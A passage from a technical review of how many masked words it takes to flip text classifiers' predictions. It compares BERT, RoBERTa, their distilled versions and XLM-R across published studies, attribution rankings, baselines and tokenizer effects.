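When both models label the same texts, one should compare them text by text. Some texts have predictions that are easy to flip for any classifier, and subtracting one model's result from the other's on each text removes much of this variation between texts.

Suppose we test two models on the same 200 texts with a budget of 2 masks. Both models flip on 76 texts, only the first on 24, only the second on 4, and neither on 96. The first model therefore flips on 50% of the texts and the second on 40%. Treating these as two separate samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 0 to 20 percentage points. Pairing the results by text narrows the interval to about 5 to 15 points, because the models' results differ on only 28 texts.

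Ramon and colleagues used a test of this kind, McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where two methods disagree. Nguyen compared averages with a paired permutation test, which randomly swaps the two results for each text many times and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. For the mean fraction, one can also repeatedly draw texts at random with replacement, recompute the difference each time, and take the middle 95% of the values as the interval. When some texts never flip, the difference in F(b) is safer because it doesn't require making up a count for them.

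These intervals don't include the variation that comes from randomness in training. Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers on top of the encoder. For BERT on film-review sentences, the two models agreed on 94% of predictions. When they agreed, the quarter of tokens ranked highest by integrated gradients overlapped by only 53% on average (tokens in both lists divided by tokens in either). A greedy search would therefore often mask different words in the two models. To attribute a difference in counts to the type of encoder, one has to train each type several times and include the variation between runs.

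### Two baselines

A mean fraction of 0.22 is hard to interpret on its own. Comparing it with the result of masking words in random order shows how much of it comes from the ranking. If one word in a ten-word text decides the label, random masking reaches that word after 5.5 masks on average, although the minimum flip count is 1. A prediction can therefore have a high count under random masking and still be very fragile.

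On very short texts, a search can't improve much on random selection. In Ramon and colleagues' tests with the linear model, the median count on airline tweets with about eight active words was 1 for every other search and 2 for random selection. On newsgroup posts with about 68 active words, the median was 2 for the other searches and 11 for random selection. Their random search was also fairly strong, since it kept a word masked only if masking it lowered the score.

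The other baseline is a classifier that has not learned the task. Zafar and colleagues kept the encoder but randomized the weights of the classification head, the trained layers on top of it. They then went through the tokens in ranked order, replacing each with the unknown-word token until the label changed. The table gives the mean percentage of tokens replaced for BERT on SST-2 and on Bios, a set of short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 occupations.

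| Ranking | SST-2, trained | SST-2, untrained head | Bios, trained | Bios, untrained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 22% | 26% | 15% | 9% |
| Random order | 61% | 49% | 51% | 25% |

SHAP beats random order even when the head is untrained, so beating random order does not show that a ranking reflects anything the classifier learned about the task. If a higher count under SHAP meant a more robust model, the untrained head would also be slightly more robust on SST-2 than a classifier with 87% accuracy. On Bios, the untrained head's prediction changes after much less masking, probably because random weights give the 28 labels similar scores.

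An untrained head can also produce the highest possible count, because a useless classifier that always predicts the same label never changes its prediction, whatever words are masked. Zafar and colleagues give this explanation for one encoder on IMDB film reviews, whose untrained figures were 99% or 100% under every ranking. Their text names the encoder as DistilBERT, but their results list these figures under RoBERTa, whose untrained accuracy of 51% on two equally common labels fits the explanation.

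## Counts for BERT and RoBERTa

Most published flip counts comparing BERT with RoBERTa come from two studies. Zafar and colleagues tested both encoders in 2021, along with a smaller version of each. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz tested BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets in *Faithful to Whom?*, the 2024 revision of their 2023 paper *Robust Infidelity*. Only one of those datasets, SST-2, appears in both studies. Both groups replaced tokens with the unknown-word token, starting with the most important, until the label changed, and then averaged the fraction replaced. Neither encoder consistently needed more masking than the other.

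### Four encoders with similar accuracy

The smaller encoders, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, were trained to imitate BERT and RoBERTa. Zafar and colleagues put the same kind of classification head on all four, which averages the token vectors, passes the result through a layer of 512 units and computes a score for each label. During training they either left the encoder unchanged or adjusted only its last two layers, so these classifiers may differ from those trained by adjusting the whole encoder.

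The four datasets were SST-2, IMDB, Bios and headlines from the Financial Phrase Bank (labelled positive, negative or neutral). On each dataset, the encoders differed in accuracy by at most four percentage points. The table gives the mean percentage of tokens replaced before the label changed, using SHAP rankings and up to 1,000 test texts per dataset.

| Dataset | Labels | Average words | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | DistilRoBERTa |
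|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Phrase Bank | 3 | 22 | 60% | 54% | 52% | 43% |
| SST-2 | 2 | 19 | 22% | 25% | 30% | 27% |
| IMDB | 2 | 227 | 10% | 19% | 11% | 13% |
| Bios | 28 | 61 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 14% |

RoBERTa needed almost twice as much masking as BERT on IMDB, slightly more on SST-2, the same amount on Bios, and less on the financial headlines. The smaller encoders follow no clear pattern either. Both needed less masking than the originals on the headlines and more on SST-2.

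The headlines have by far the highest figures. Changing BERT's prediction requires masking 60% of an average headline, or about 13 words, even though the classifier has three labels. This is probably because a headline with most of its words hidden contains no good or bad news, so one already labelled neutral tends to stay neutral. The most common label is also 47 percentage points more frequent than the rarest.

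These averages evidently count a text as fully masked if its prediction never flipped, because an untrained classifier that always predicted the same label scored 99% or 100%. Zafar and colleagues did not report how many texts this applied to, but a small group of such reviews could account for the whole difference between BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB. Suppose every BERT prediction flipped, after an average of 10% of tokens were masked. If RoBERTa's predictions also flipped after 10% on average, except for one review in ten whose prediction never flipped, its mean would be 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100% = 19%.

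### The ranking changes the count more than the encoder does

For the same BERT classifier on IMDB, changing a prediction requires masking a mean of 10% of the words when SHAP sets the order, 39% when integrated gradients set it, and 58% when the order is random. In a review of average length, that is roughly 23, 89 and 132 words.

| Ranking on IMDB | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 10% | 19% |
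| Integrated gradients, by length | 39% | 47% |
| SmoothGrad, by length | 45% | 52% |
| Gradient, by length | 46% | 53% |
| Random order | 58% | 58% |
| Integrated gradients, by dot product | 74% | 64% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several slightly altered copies of the text's vectors. All gradient methods produce one number for each dimension of a token's vector and must combine these numbers into a single score. Zafar and colleagues mainly scored tokens "by length", using the length of the vector that these numbers form, which ignores their signs. They also scored tokens "by dot product", using the dot product of that vector with the token's input vector, which can be negative.

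With the dot product, integrated gradients did worse than random order for both encoders on IMDB, and BERT needed more masking than RoBERTa instead of less. The same reversal occurred narrowly on SST-2, where the fractions masked were 38% for BERT and 48% for RoBERTa by length, but 71% and 70% by dot product. A technical choice in one attribution method can change which encoder seems more robust.

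SHAP gave the lowest mean for every encoder and dataset, so its figures are the best upper bounds available here. It took more computation, scoring about 2,500 altered copies of an average IMDB review, whereas integrated gradients used 50 steps. SHAP also had an advantage because it hid tokens with the same unknown-word token as the flip test. Pham and colleagues found that rankings tend to score better when the test uses the same replacement token that was used to compute them.

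The words that an interpretability method ranks highest don't always flip a label sooner than random words. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* compared 8,000 pairs of rankings for a BERT classifier on each of three datasets. One ranking in each pair came from LIME, leave-one-out or a gradient method, and the other was random. The method's ranking flipped the label after a smaller fraction of tokens in 65% of pairs on SST, 72% on IMDB and 66% on AG News. The remaining pairs include ties, such as those where neither ranking flipped the label, so the random ranking didn't necessarily win them all. The average over the three datasets was 68% for BERT and 64% for a convolutional network that the study also tested.

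### New heads and untrained heads

Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers from different starting weights. The two classifiers in each pair agreed on 88% to 98% of predictions, depending on the encoder and dataset, but their importance rankings agreed much less. The table gives the overlap between the top quarter of tokens in each ranking. If both quarters were chosen at random from a long text, the overlap would be about 14%.

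| Dataset | BERT, SHAP | RoBERTa, SHAP | BERT, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Phrase Bank | 57% | 55% | 46% | 35% |
| SST-2 | 63% | 65% | 53% | 37% |
| IMDB | 68% | 50% | 65% | 36% |
| Bios | 72% | 71% | 49% | 51% |

On IMDB, RoBERTa's rankings changed more between versions than BERT's under both methods, although the two RoBERTa classifiers agreed on 97% of reviews. Zafar and colleagues measured flip counts for only one of the two versions, and we can't infer how much the counts differ from the overlap in rankings, because two different sets of words can have the same size. Crothers and colleagues cite this study as evidence that identical models trained from different starting weights get dramatically different scores. The published figures support that claim for the rankings but don't show whether it holds for the counts.

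The untrained heads give some idea of how much random weights can affect the SHAP fractions. The fractions with these heads were 56% for BERT and 19% for RoBERTa on the financial headlines, 26% and 40% on SST-2, 9% and 99% on IMDB, and 9% and 11% on Bios. The gap between the encoders is larger than with trained heads on all four datasets. Training the head evidently removes much of this variation, but with only one classifier per encoder, a three-point difference like the one on SST-2 with trained heads is hard to attribute to the encoders.

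An untrained head is also an incomplete control, because the encoder below it kept its weights, including any that training had adjusted. On SST-2, where the two labels are almost equally common, BERT with an untrained head was right only 21% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Reversing its answers would make it 79% accurate, so it must be separating positive from negative sentences fairly well and giving each group the wrong label. SHAP can therefore find sentiment words even when the head is random, which probably explains part of its success in this test.

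The overlap between trained and untrained classifiers averaged 69% for plain gradients and 29% for SHAP. Between two trained versions, it was 68% for gradients and 65% for SHAP. Gradient rankings therefore seem to depend mostly on the encoder and little on what the head has learned, so a count based on them may be less informative about the trained classifier than one based on SHAP.

Zafar and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the unstable rankings but did not test them. One is redundant evidence, since two classifiers can rely on different words of praise in the same review. Another is that classifiers sometimes remain confident after losing most of their input.

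### Fidelity and never-flipping texts

Crothers and colleagues used classifiers that other researchers had trained for TCAB, a benchmark of attacks on text classifiers. TCAB includes a BERT and a RoBERTa model for each task. They chose SST-2, tweets about climate change, and two collections of online comments labelled for toxicity, one from Wikipedia and one called Civil Comments. They ranked tokens with integrated gradients, using 30 steps from an input of zeros.

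Unlike the earlier study, this one reports the number of texts whose prediction never changed. In the table, the mean fraction is 1 minus the published fidelity score. F1 is an average over the labels.

| Dataset | Encoder | F1 | Mean fraction masked | Texts that never flip | Mean fraction among texts that flip (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 0.910 | 50.9% | 35.0% | 24% |
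| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 0.920 | 54.5% | 35.5% | 29% |
| Wikipedia toxicity | BERT | 0.903 | 69.6% | 9.0% | 67% |
| Wikipedia toxicity | RoBERTa | 0.907 | 88.2% | 86.0% | 16% |
| Civil Comments | BERT | 0.836 | 89.7% | 88.0% | 14% |
| Civil Comments | RoBERTa | 0.830 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 17% |
| Climate tweets | BERT | 0.650 | 32.2% | 5.5% | 28% |
| Climate tweets | RoBERTa | 0.746 | 27.8% | 14.0% | 16% |

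The last column is calculated from the study's published figures and does not appear in the study itself. It uses the earlier formula for leaving out texts whose prediction never flips, (m − q)/(1 − q). On the Wikipedia comments, this gives (0.696 − 0.090)/0.910 = 0.67 for BERT and (0.882 − 0.860)/0.140 = 0.16 for RoBERTa.

The calculation assumes that both published figures describe the same texts. Two facts are consistent with this assumption but don't prove it. Crothers and colleagues mention a sample of 1,600 records split evenly between the eight classifiers, or 200 each, and all eight never-flipping shares are exact multiples of 1/200. The mean fraction is also at least as large as the never-flipping share in every row, as it must be if never-flipping texts count as 1.

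Almost all of RoBERTa's 88.2% mean on the Wikipedia comments comes from texts that never flip, which contribute 86 points, while the texts that flip add 2.2. For BERT, the never-flipping texts contribute 9 points and the others 60.6. RoBERTa seems considerably more robust by the mean alone, but among the texts that flip, BERT needs about four times as much masking.

The two averages cover different sets of comments, so they don't show that RoBERTa is more fragile than BERT on any given comment. If each sample had 200 texts, BERT's 67% is an average over 182 comments and RoBERTa's 16% is an average over 28. Those 28 are by definition the comments on which masking can change RoBERTa's label, and BERT may also change its label after little masking on them. Comparing the models' fragility would require counts for both on the same comments.

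Most of the difference would be explained if the BERT classifier labels a comment made up of unknown-word tokens "toxic" and the RoBERTa classifier labels it "not toxic". BERT's prediction would then have to flip on every comment it first labels "not toxic", though often very late in the masking, and would never flip on most comments it first labels "toxic". RoBERTa would do the reverse, like the toxicity classifier in the earlier example.

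The figures closely fit this explanation. BERT's prediction never changed on 9% of comments, roughly the share that are toxic, and changed on the rest after two thirds of the tokens were masked. RoBERTa's prediction changed on only 14% of comments, after about one sixth of the tokens were masked. On Civil Comments, most of both classifiers' predictions never change and the rest change early, as with RoBERTa on Wikipedia. The explanation remains a conjecture because Crothers and colleagues don't give results by predicted label. One could test it by running each classifier on rows of unknown-word tokens of different lengths. If it is right, the largest difference between BERT and RoBERTa in either study depends mainly on how these two particular classifiers label a text with no words in it.

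The two encoders differ less on the other datasets. On SST-2, they have almost the same number of texts that never flip, 70 and 71 out of 200, so the difference in means comes from the texts that do flip. The calculated averages for those texts are 24% and 29%, each based on about 130 texts. If the fractions vary from text to text with a standard deviation of around 25 points, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so a 5-point difference could easily be chance.

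On Civil Comments, masking flips only 24 of BERT's predictions and 12 of RoBERTa's, too few to support any comparison. The climate tweets have enough flips, 189 for BERT and 172 for RoBERTa, but the two parts of the average differ in opposite directions. More of RoBERTa's predictions never flip, but those that do flip after 16% of the tokens are masked, compared with 28% for BERT. RoBERTa is also much better at classifying these tweets, with an F1 score almost ten points higher.

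### Shifts in the encoder's vectors

To explain the differences, Crothers and colleagues compared the encoder's vectors for texts before and after masking, measuring how far the average vector moved and how much the values varied. As masking replaced more tokens with the unknown-word token, the vectors grew more uniform. On the Wikipedia comments, RoBERTa's vectors changed less on average than BERT's, and the researchers suggest this as a possible reason why so many of RoBERTa's predictions never flipped.

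Crothers and colleagues also drew two-dimensional maps of the vectors with UMAP, a method designed to keep similar items close together. Their finding that two masks move an SST-2 text far from ordinary texts comes from these maps. The Wikipedia comments in their sample averaged 97 tokens, and each mask moved them less, but changing BERT's prediction took far more masks, about 68 for a comment of that length. They infer that a prediction may change because the text has moved so far from the training data, particularly where masking shouldn't affect the correct label. One example is a harmless comment that is classified as toxic after two thirds of its words are masked.

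On SST-2, about 35% of each encoder's predictions never change, even when no words are left. Moving a text away from the training data is therefore not enough to flip its label. The direction of the movement must also matter, since a strange text can still fall on the same side of the boundary between two labels.

In the Wikipedia comparison, RoBERTa's small shifts and its many texts whose labels never change may also be two measurements of the same thing, in which case neither explains the other. Fine-tuning adjusts an encoder so that texts with different labels have different vectors. The vector will therefore usually have moved far when a label changes, and may have moved less when the label stays the same. A stronger test would use a single classifier, mask the same number of tokens in each text, and check whether the size of the early shift predicts which labels change later.

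Both studies hid words by replacing them with the unknown-word token, which was even rarer in RoBERTa's training than in BERT's. That could also have caused differences between the models. Neither study repeated the comparison with the mask token.

### Whether either encoder needs more masks

Using the SHAP figures from Zafar and colleagues, the two studies contain eight comparisons of mean fractions between BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa has the higher mean in five: SST-2 in both studies, IMDB, the Wikipedia comments and Civil Comments. BERT has the higher mean on the financial headlines and the climate tweets, and the two are level on Bios. Leaving out the tie, a fair coin tossed seven times would split five to two or more unevenly about 45% of the time. With the calculated fractions among flipping texts for the second study instead, each model has the higher mean on two of that study's four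 datasets.

The results are closest to consistent on film reviews. RoBERTa needed more masking than BERT on SST-2 in both studies, and also on IMDB. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, found a similar pattern when they deleted up to ten words from each of 1,000 test texts per dataset, in the order given by LIME. They measured AOPC, the average fall in the probability of the original label, and it was far smaller for RoBERTa than for BERT on three sentiment datasets.

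Yoo and Qi took this as a hint that RoBERTa might be less interpretable. Crothers and colleagues reject that interpretation and attribute the difference to how each model happens to respond to incomplete texts. They propose calling the property "sensitivity to iterative masking", which describes the measurement without implying that a model with a low score is harder to interpret.

Even for film reviews, the search may explain part of the difference. Edin and colleagues found that, in models trained on IMDB, rankings were further from the best order for RoBERTa than for BERT. RoBERTa's 19% on IMDB may therefore overstate its true minimum more than BERT's 10% does. Yoo and Qi's AOPC scores may also differ between the two encoders partly because their probabilities are scaled differently.

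Results for the same encoder also vary a good deal between studies. With integrated gradients on film-review sentences, BERT's mean fraction is 38% in Zafar and colleagues' study and 51% in Crothers and colleagues'. RoBERTa's is 48% and 54.5% in the same studies, and 40% in Zhou and Shah's, which deleted words instead of masking them. BERT and RoBERTa differed by only 10 points in the first study and about 4 in the second. How researchers trained the head, chose the sentences and hid the words seems to matter at least as much as which encoder they used.

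Fine-tuning data can have an even larger effect. When Crothers and colleagues retrained BERT on a mixture of ordinary and attacked texts, its mean fraction on ordinary comments from Civil Comments fell from 90% to between 20% and 68%, depending on the attack. The largest drop, 70 percentage points, is greater than any difference between BERT and RoBERTa in the table above.

The most consistent result is that RoBERTa has a higher share of texts whose prediction never flips than BERT on all four of Crothers and colleagues' datasets. The difference is only one text on SST-2, but it is 8.5 points on the climate tweets and 6 points on Civil Comments, more than sampling error would usually produce with 200 texts each. However, each figure comes from one trained classifier, and another training run could change how that classifier labels a text full of placeholders. Several runs per encoder and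 dataset would show whether RoBERTa tends to keep its labels more often.

### Newer encoders

There seem to be no published flip counts for ModernBERT, the best-known recent encoder, and recent comparisons measure other things. ModernBERT was released in 2024 and is trained to predict hidden words, as BERT is, with changes that make training and use faster.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) comes closest. It applies attribution methods to BERT and ModernBERT in a controlled setting where neither particular words nor their positions should indicate the label, and looks for methods that favour some words or positions anyway. It also considers how the two encoders represent word order. BERT learned a separate vector for each position, while ModernBERT rotates the vectors it uses to compute attention, which may reduce a bias towards certain positions. If so, ModernBERT's greedy counts could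 be closer to the minimum, because the search would waste fewer masks on words that rank highly only because of their position, but no one seems to have tested this.

The study also measures how the probability of the correct label changes after removing either the top-ranked token or everything else. These measurements are related to the first step of a greedy search, but a large fall in probability does not necessarily change the label. Papers also name such measurements differently, so comparing their scores requires checking the definitions. This study calls the effect of removing the top token "sufficiency", whereas *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* calls the effect of removing important tokens "comprehensiveness" and uses "sufficiency" for the effect of keeping only those tokens.

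Newer attribution methods could also lower the published counts for the older encoders. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) introduces a method based on the network's internal activations and tests it on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Llama-2. On DistilBERT, its AOPC was 1.31 times that of the next best method when the most important tokens were removed first. This suggests that counts from attention-based rankings could be lower, but it doesn't show that the new ranking would beat SHAP, because the competing methods in these tests used attention or activations.

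*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still presents the flip fraction as a way to judge explanations, with a lower value meaning a more faithful explanation. It adds that agreement between such measures is questionable, since the explanation with the best flip fraction can have the worst sufficiency score. Its example is a convolutional network's prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Of four explanations, LIME's ranked first by flip fraction and last by sufficiency, while leave-one-out's had the opposite ranks.

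A fair comparison of encoders would also need to separate the effects of their design from those of their pretraining data, which no flip-count study of BERT and RoBERTa has done. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) did this for accuracy by retraining ModernBERT under the same conditions as earlier models and comparing it with DeBERTaV3. ModernBERT was faster, but DeBERTaV3 performed better and learned more from limited data. Better pretraining data brought only small gains. Running the same flip search on encoders matched in this way, with several fine-tuning runs of each, would show whether their design affects how many words must be masked.

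## XLM-R and the problem of different tokenizers

BERT's and RoBERTa's tokenizers leave more than nine in ten English words whole, so counting tokens instead of words makes little difference when comparing those two encoders. XLM-R uses one vocabulary for 100 languages, and its tokenizer splits about a quarter of English words. The number of tokens that must be masked to change a prediction can therefore differ between XLM-R and RoBERTa, even when masking the same words changes both models' predictions.

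### Words against tokens

Suppose two models classify the same ten-word review, and masking one word flips the label in both. Model A's tokenizer keeps that word whole and splits the review into 12 tokens. Model B's tokenizer splits the word into four tokens and the whole review into 20.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Words masked | 1 | 1 |
| Share of words | 10% | 10% |
| Tokens masked | 1 | 4 |
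| Share of tokens | 8% | 20% |

Model B seems to need more than twice as much masking when we count tokens. Dividing by the length of the text doesn't correct this, because the tokenizer splits the decisive word more than the rest. The error can also make model B seem the more fragile of the two. If its tokenizer kept the decisive word whole and split the others, the label would flip after masking 1 of 20 tokens, or 5%.

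The fraction of words masked and the fraction of tokens masked agree only when the masked words split into as many tokens, on average, as the words in the whole text. Common words such as "the" usually stay whole, but the words that tend to decide sentiment or toxicity, such as slang, insults and rarer adjectives, are often split. Token fractions are therefore likely to make an encoder look too robust if its tokenizer splits many words.

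A search over tokens can also stop partway through a word. Masking one of the four pieces might flip model B's label, which gives a token count of 1 with most of the word still visible. Or it might change almost nothing, because the encoder can predict the missing piece from its neighbours. Zhao and Aletras give the example of the Spanish word "desagradable" (unpleasant), which is a single token in Spanish BERT but is split into "desa", "grada" and "ble" by mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT. If only "grada" is masked, the visible "desa" and "ble" strongly hint at the full word.

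### Masking and scoring whole words

Whole-word masking avoids this by hiding all the pieces of a word together. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) used it to test how well mBERT and XLM-R restore a missing word when the rest of the sentence is out of order. They chose the word before tokenizing the sentence and then replaced each of its pieces with the mask token, so both models lost the same word. To compute a flip count in the same way, one can fix the word boundaries in the raw text once for all models, record which tokens belong to each word, mask those tokens together, and count words.

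Some differences remain. Masking a word with four pieces leaves four placeholders, so the encoder's input still shows that the missing word was long or rare. Using a single placeholder per word would remove this clue but shift the positions of later words. Feldman and colleagues also excluded words of more than six pieces, and they note that a word can have seven pieces in one tokenizer and five in the other. In a flip count, such a limit would mean that some words could be masked for one model but not the other. Chinese has no spaces between words, so someone must first decide where each word ends. Feldman and colleagues took their sentences from treebanks, which are collections in which linguists have already marked the words.

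The search also needs one score per word, and most attribution methods give one per token. If a word has m pieces with scores φ₁ to φₘ, the two usual choices are

sum: φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ
mean: (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ) / m.

Suppose a tokenizer splits a word into four pieces with scores of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The sum is 0.6 and the mean is 0.15. An unsplit word with a score of 0.2 ranks below the split word by the sum and above it by the mean, so the choice between sum and mean can change which word a greedy search masks first.

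*Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn, 2025) ranks words in Polish texts by the mean score of their tokens. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) sums token scores to get sentence scores, and the same reasoning applies to words. With SHAP and integrated gradients, the token scores plus the model's output for an empty text add up to its output for the full text. The sum over a word's pieces is then that word's share of the output, if the pieces contribute independently. This doesn't hold for rankings by gradient length, where a sum favours words with many pieces.

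Hiding whole words while computing SHAP scores can also avoid the choice. The ten-word review has 1,024 combinations of visible words but more than a million combinations of model B's 20 tokens, so the same number of model calls covers a much larger share of the word combinations. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues found that SHAP's rankings varied less between runs when they used sentences as the unit, but they did not test words.

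### A comparison in five languages

The most extensive comparison of XLM-R with monolingual encoders measures changes in probability, not flipped predictions. In 2024, Zhao and Aletras fine-tuned two multilingual encoders, mBERT and XLM-R, and ten monolingual ones, a BERT and a RoBERTa model for each of English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi, on three tasks per language. They ranked tokens with five attribution methods: attention, attention times its gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a blank input.

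Their most relevant measure here is comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted label's probability after removing the top-ranked tokens. They removed 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens (1%, 5% and 10% in long texts), divided each fall by the fall for a blank text, and averaged the results. They then divided this average by the score of a random ranking, so a value of 1 means the ranking did no better than chance. The table gives the average over tasks and attribution methods.

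| Language | Monolingual BERT | mBERT | Monolingual RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.525 | 1.604 | 1.588 | 1.210 |
| Chinese | 1.142 | 1.271 | 1.156 | 1.000 |
| Spanish | 1.046 | 1.214 | 1.176 | 1.055 |
| French | 1.057 | 1.259 | 1.510 | 1.055 |
| Hindi | 1.177 | 1.157 | 1.097 | 1.084 |

XLM-R scored below monolingual RoBERTa in every language, though only slightly in Hindi, while mBERT scored above monolingual BERT in every language except Hindi. Accuracy doesn't explain the pattern, since XLM-R was slightly less accurate than RoBERTa in English (84.1% against 85.2%) but more accurate in French (85.1% against 82.2%).

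The English averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table averages the published scores over the five attribution methods for each English dataset.

| Dataset | BERT | mBERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 1.43 | 1.27 | 1.45 | 0.97 |
| AG News (topics) | 2.15 | 2.54 | 1.80 | 1.67 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.51 | 0.98 |

XLM-R's English score of 1.210 comes entirely from AG News. On the other two datasets, its rankings did slightly worse than random ones. mBERT's lead over BERT also comes from AG News, since BERT was ahead on film reviews.

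Zhao and Aletras repeated the comparison with a softer perturbation, which alters each token in proportion to its importance score instead of removing it or leaving it alone. The gaps almost vanished. Soft comprehensiveness was 1.200 for English RoBERTa and 1.195 for XLM-R, and in French 1.095 and 1.099. Zhao and Aletras suggest that the soft version is less sensitive to tokenization because it uses the scores of all the tokens, with no cut-off at a fixed percentage. But it may also be worse at detecting real differences between encoders, since all twenty soft comprehensiveness scores lie between 0.995 and 1.204 and vary mainly by language and hardly at all by encoder.

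### Size or tokenizer

Zhao and Aletras considered two explanations for the original gaps. The first is model size, since XLM-R has more than twice as many parameters as English RoBERTa. But nearly all the extra parameters are in the vectors for its larger vocabulary. XLM-R has about 200,000 more tokens, each with a vector of 768 numbers, which adds about 154 million parameters, and the two models differ by 153 million. The layers that process these vectors are the same size in both models. A larger vocabulary also accounts for the difference in size between mBERT and BERT.

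The larger version of XLM-R, which has 550 million parameters and twice as many layers as the base model, is a better test of the effect of size. Its average gap to RoBERTa in sufficiency, which measures how well the top-ranked tokens alone preserve the prediction, was 0.186, compared with 0.100 for the base model. The gap in comprehensiveness was slightly smaller than the base model's (0.197 against 0.226). Zhao and Aletras conclude that larger multilingual models have less faithful explanations than their monolingual counterparts, but only the sufficiency scores clearly support this.

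The second explanation is tokenization. They measured fertility, the average number of tokens per word, and the splitting ratio, the share of words that the tokenizer splits. The table gives fertility, with the splitting ratio in brackets. (The summary table in the paper appears to have its BERT and RoBERTa headings swapped, so these figures follow the detailed results.)

| Tokenizer | English | Spanish | French |
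|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual BERT | 1.12 (6%) | 1.28 (9%) | 1.46 (13%) |
| mBERT | 1.18 (11%) | 1.37 (15%) | 1.46 (14%) |
| Monolingual RoBERTa | 1.12 (8%) | 1.29 (20%) | 1.34 (21%) |
| XLM-R | 1.32 (26%) | 1.41 (30%) | 1.53 (32%) |

XLM-R splits the most words in all three languages despite having by far the largest vocabulary, perhaps because so much of that vocabulary serves other languages. Multilingual models tended to have lower relative comprehensiveness the more their tokenizer's fertility exceeded that of its monolingual counterpart, with a correlation of −0.91.

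That figure is calculated from six pairs of models and uses scores from the large version of XLM-R. The base version's scores give −0.94, so the choice of version matters little. A bigger weakness is that the six pairs form two groups. The three XLM-R pairs have large fertility gaps and low relative scores, while the three mBERT pairs have small gaps and high relative scores. Any other difference between XLM-R and mBERT, such as pretraining data, could produce a similar correlation.

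The Hindi results count against this explanation. The Hindi RoBERTa tokenizer produces 3.67 tokens per word, while XLM-R's produces 1.52. If heavy splitting lowered comprehensiveness, XLM-R should have scored much higher than Hindi RoBERTa, but it scored 1.084 against 1.097. Zhao and Aletras left Hindi out of this calculation because the two models' scores hardly differed.

Zhao and Aletras got better evidence by replacing XLM-R's tokenizer with that of French RoBERTa and building vectors for the new tokens from those of similar tokens in the old vocabulary. Comprehensiveness on the French tasks, averaged over the five attribution methods, rose from 1.055 to 1.370, which closes about two thirds of the gap to French RoBERTa's 1.510. An English RoBERTa model adapted to French with the same tokenizer scored 1.345. The swap also changed the token vectors and the vocabulary size, and it was tested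 only in French, the language with the largest gap. Still, most of XLM-R's disadvantage in French disappeared even though the layers above the vocabulary started from the same pretrained weights.

Tokenization can change a language model's prediction even when every word stays visible. For example, a vocabulary may allow "revolution" as one token or as "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on randomly chosen splits of the same text. A small Llama model's accuracy fell by 29.8% on a task that was unusually sensitive to splits because it asked about the letters within words. A larger Llama model's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 72.3% on such questions but only from 68.4% to 65.2% on common-sense questions. Training on random splits made the models more robust. Steger and colleagues did not test BERT-type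 encoders, but their results suggest that counting whole words solves only part of the problem. It gives XLM-R and RoBERTa the same unit, but each model's response to a word still depends on how its tokenizer splits it.

### What the scores imply for flip counts

These scores are relative to a random ranking, so they don't show whether XLM-R needs more masks than RoBERTa. Suppose removing the top-ranked tokens lowers one model's probability by 0.60 and removing random tokens lowers it by 0.40, while the drops are 0.15 and 0.10 for another model. Both models score 1.5, but the first is much more sensitive to masking, and its labels would probably flip sooner.

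Judging by these scores, a static greedy search with one of these rankings would probably overstate the minimum flip count more for XLM-R than for RoBERTa. On film reviews, XLM-R's rankings were no better than chance. In Zhou and Shah's comparison, random order took more than twice as many deletions as LIME, so a search with rankings this poor could make XLM-R look much more robust than it is. Between mBERT and monolingual BERT, the search would usually overstate the count more for monolingual BERT.

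All five methods use the network's gradients, activations or attention weights. Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP, which hide words and measure the effect, are not among them, so it is unknown whether they also do worse on XLM-R. A fairer comparison would search adaptively over whole words and use a random-order run for each model as a baseline.

### Other evidence on XLM-R

No one seems to have published flip or edit counts that compare XLM-R with BERT or RoBERTa on sentiment or hate speech. *Boosting Accuracy and Interpretability in Multilingual Hate Speech Detection Through Layer Freezing* (2026) compares mBERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R on both tasks and finds that XLM-R performs best, but it uses LIME to show which words contributed to a prediction instead of counting how many must change to flip it.

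In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) merged token scores into word scores and measured how far confidence fell after removing the top-ranked words. They used RoBERTa for English posts and XLM-R for posts mixing Hindi and English. With integrated gradients, removing a fixed number of words lowered confidence by 0.72 for RoBERTa and 0.41 for XLM-R. Removing every word above a score threshold instead lowered it by 0.74 for RoBERTa and 0.82 for XLM-R. Which model's confidence fell more therefore depends on how the words were selected, and because the posts also differ, neither result isolates the effect of the encoder.

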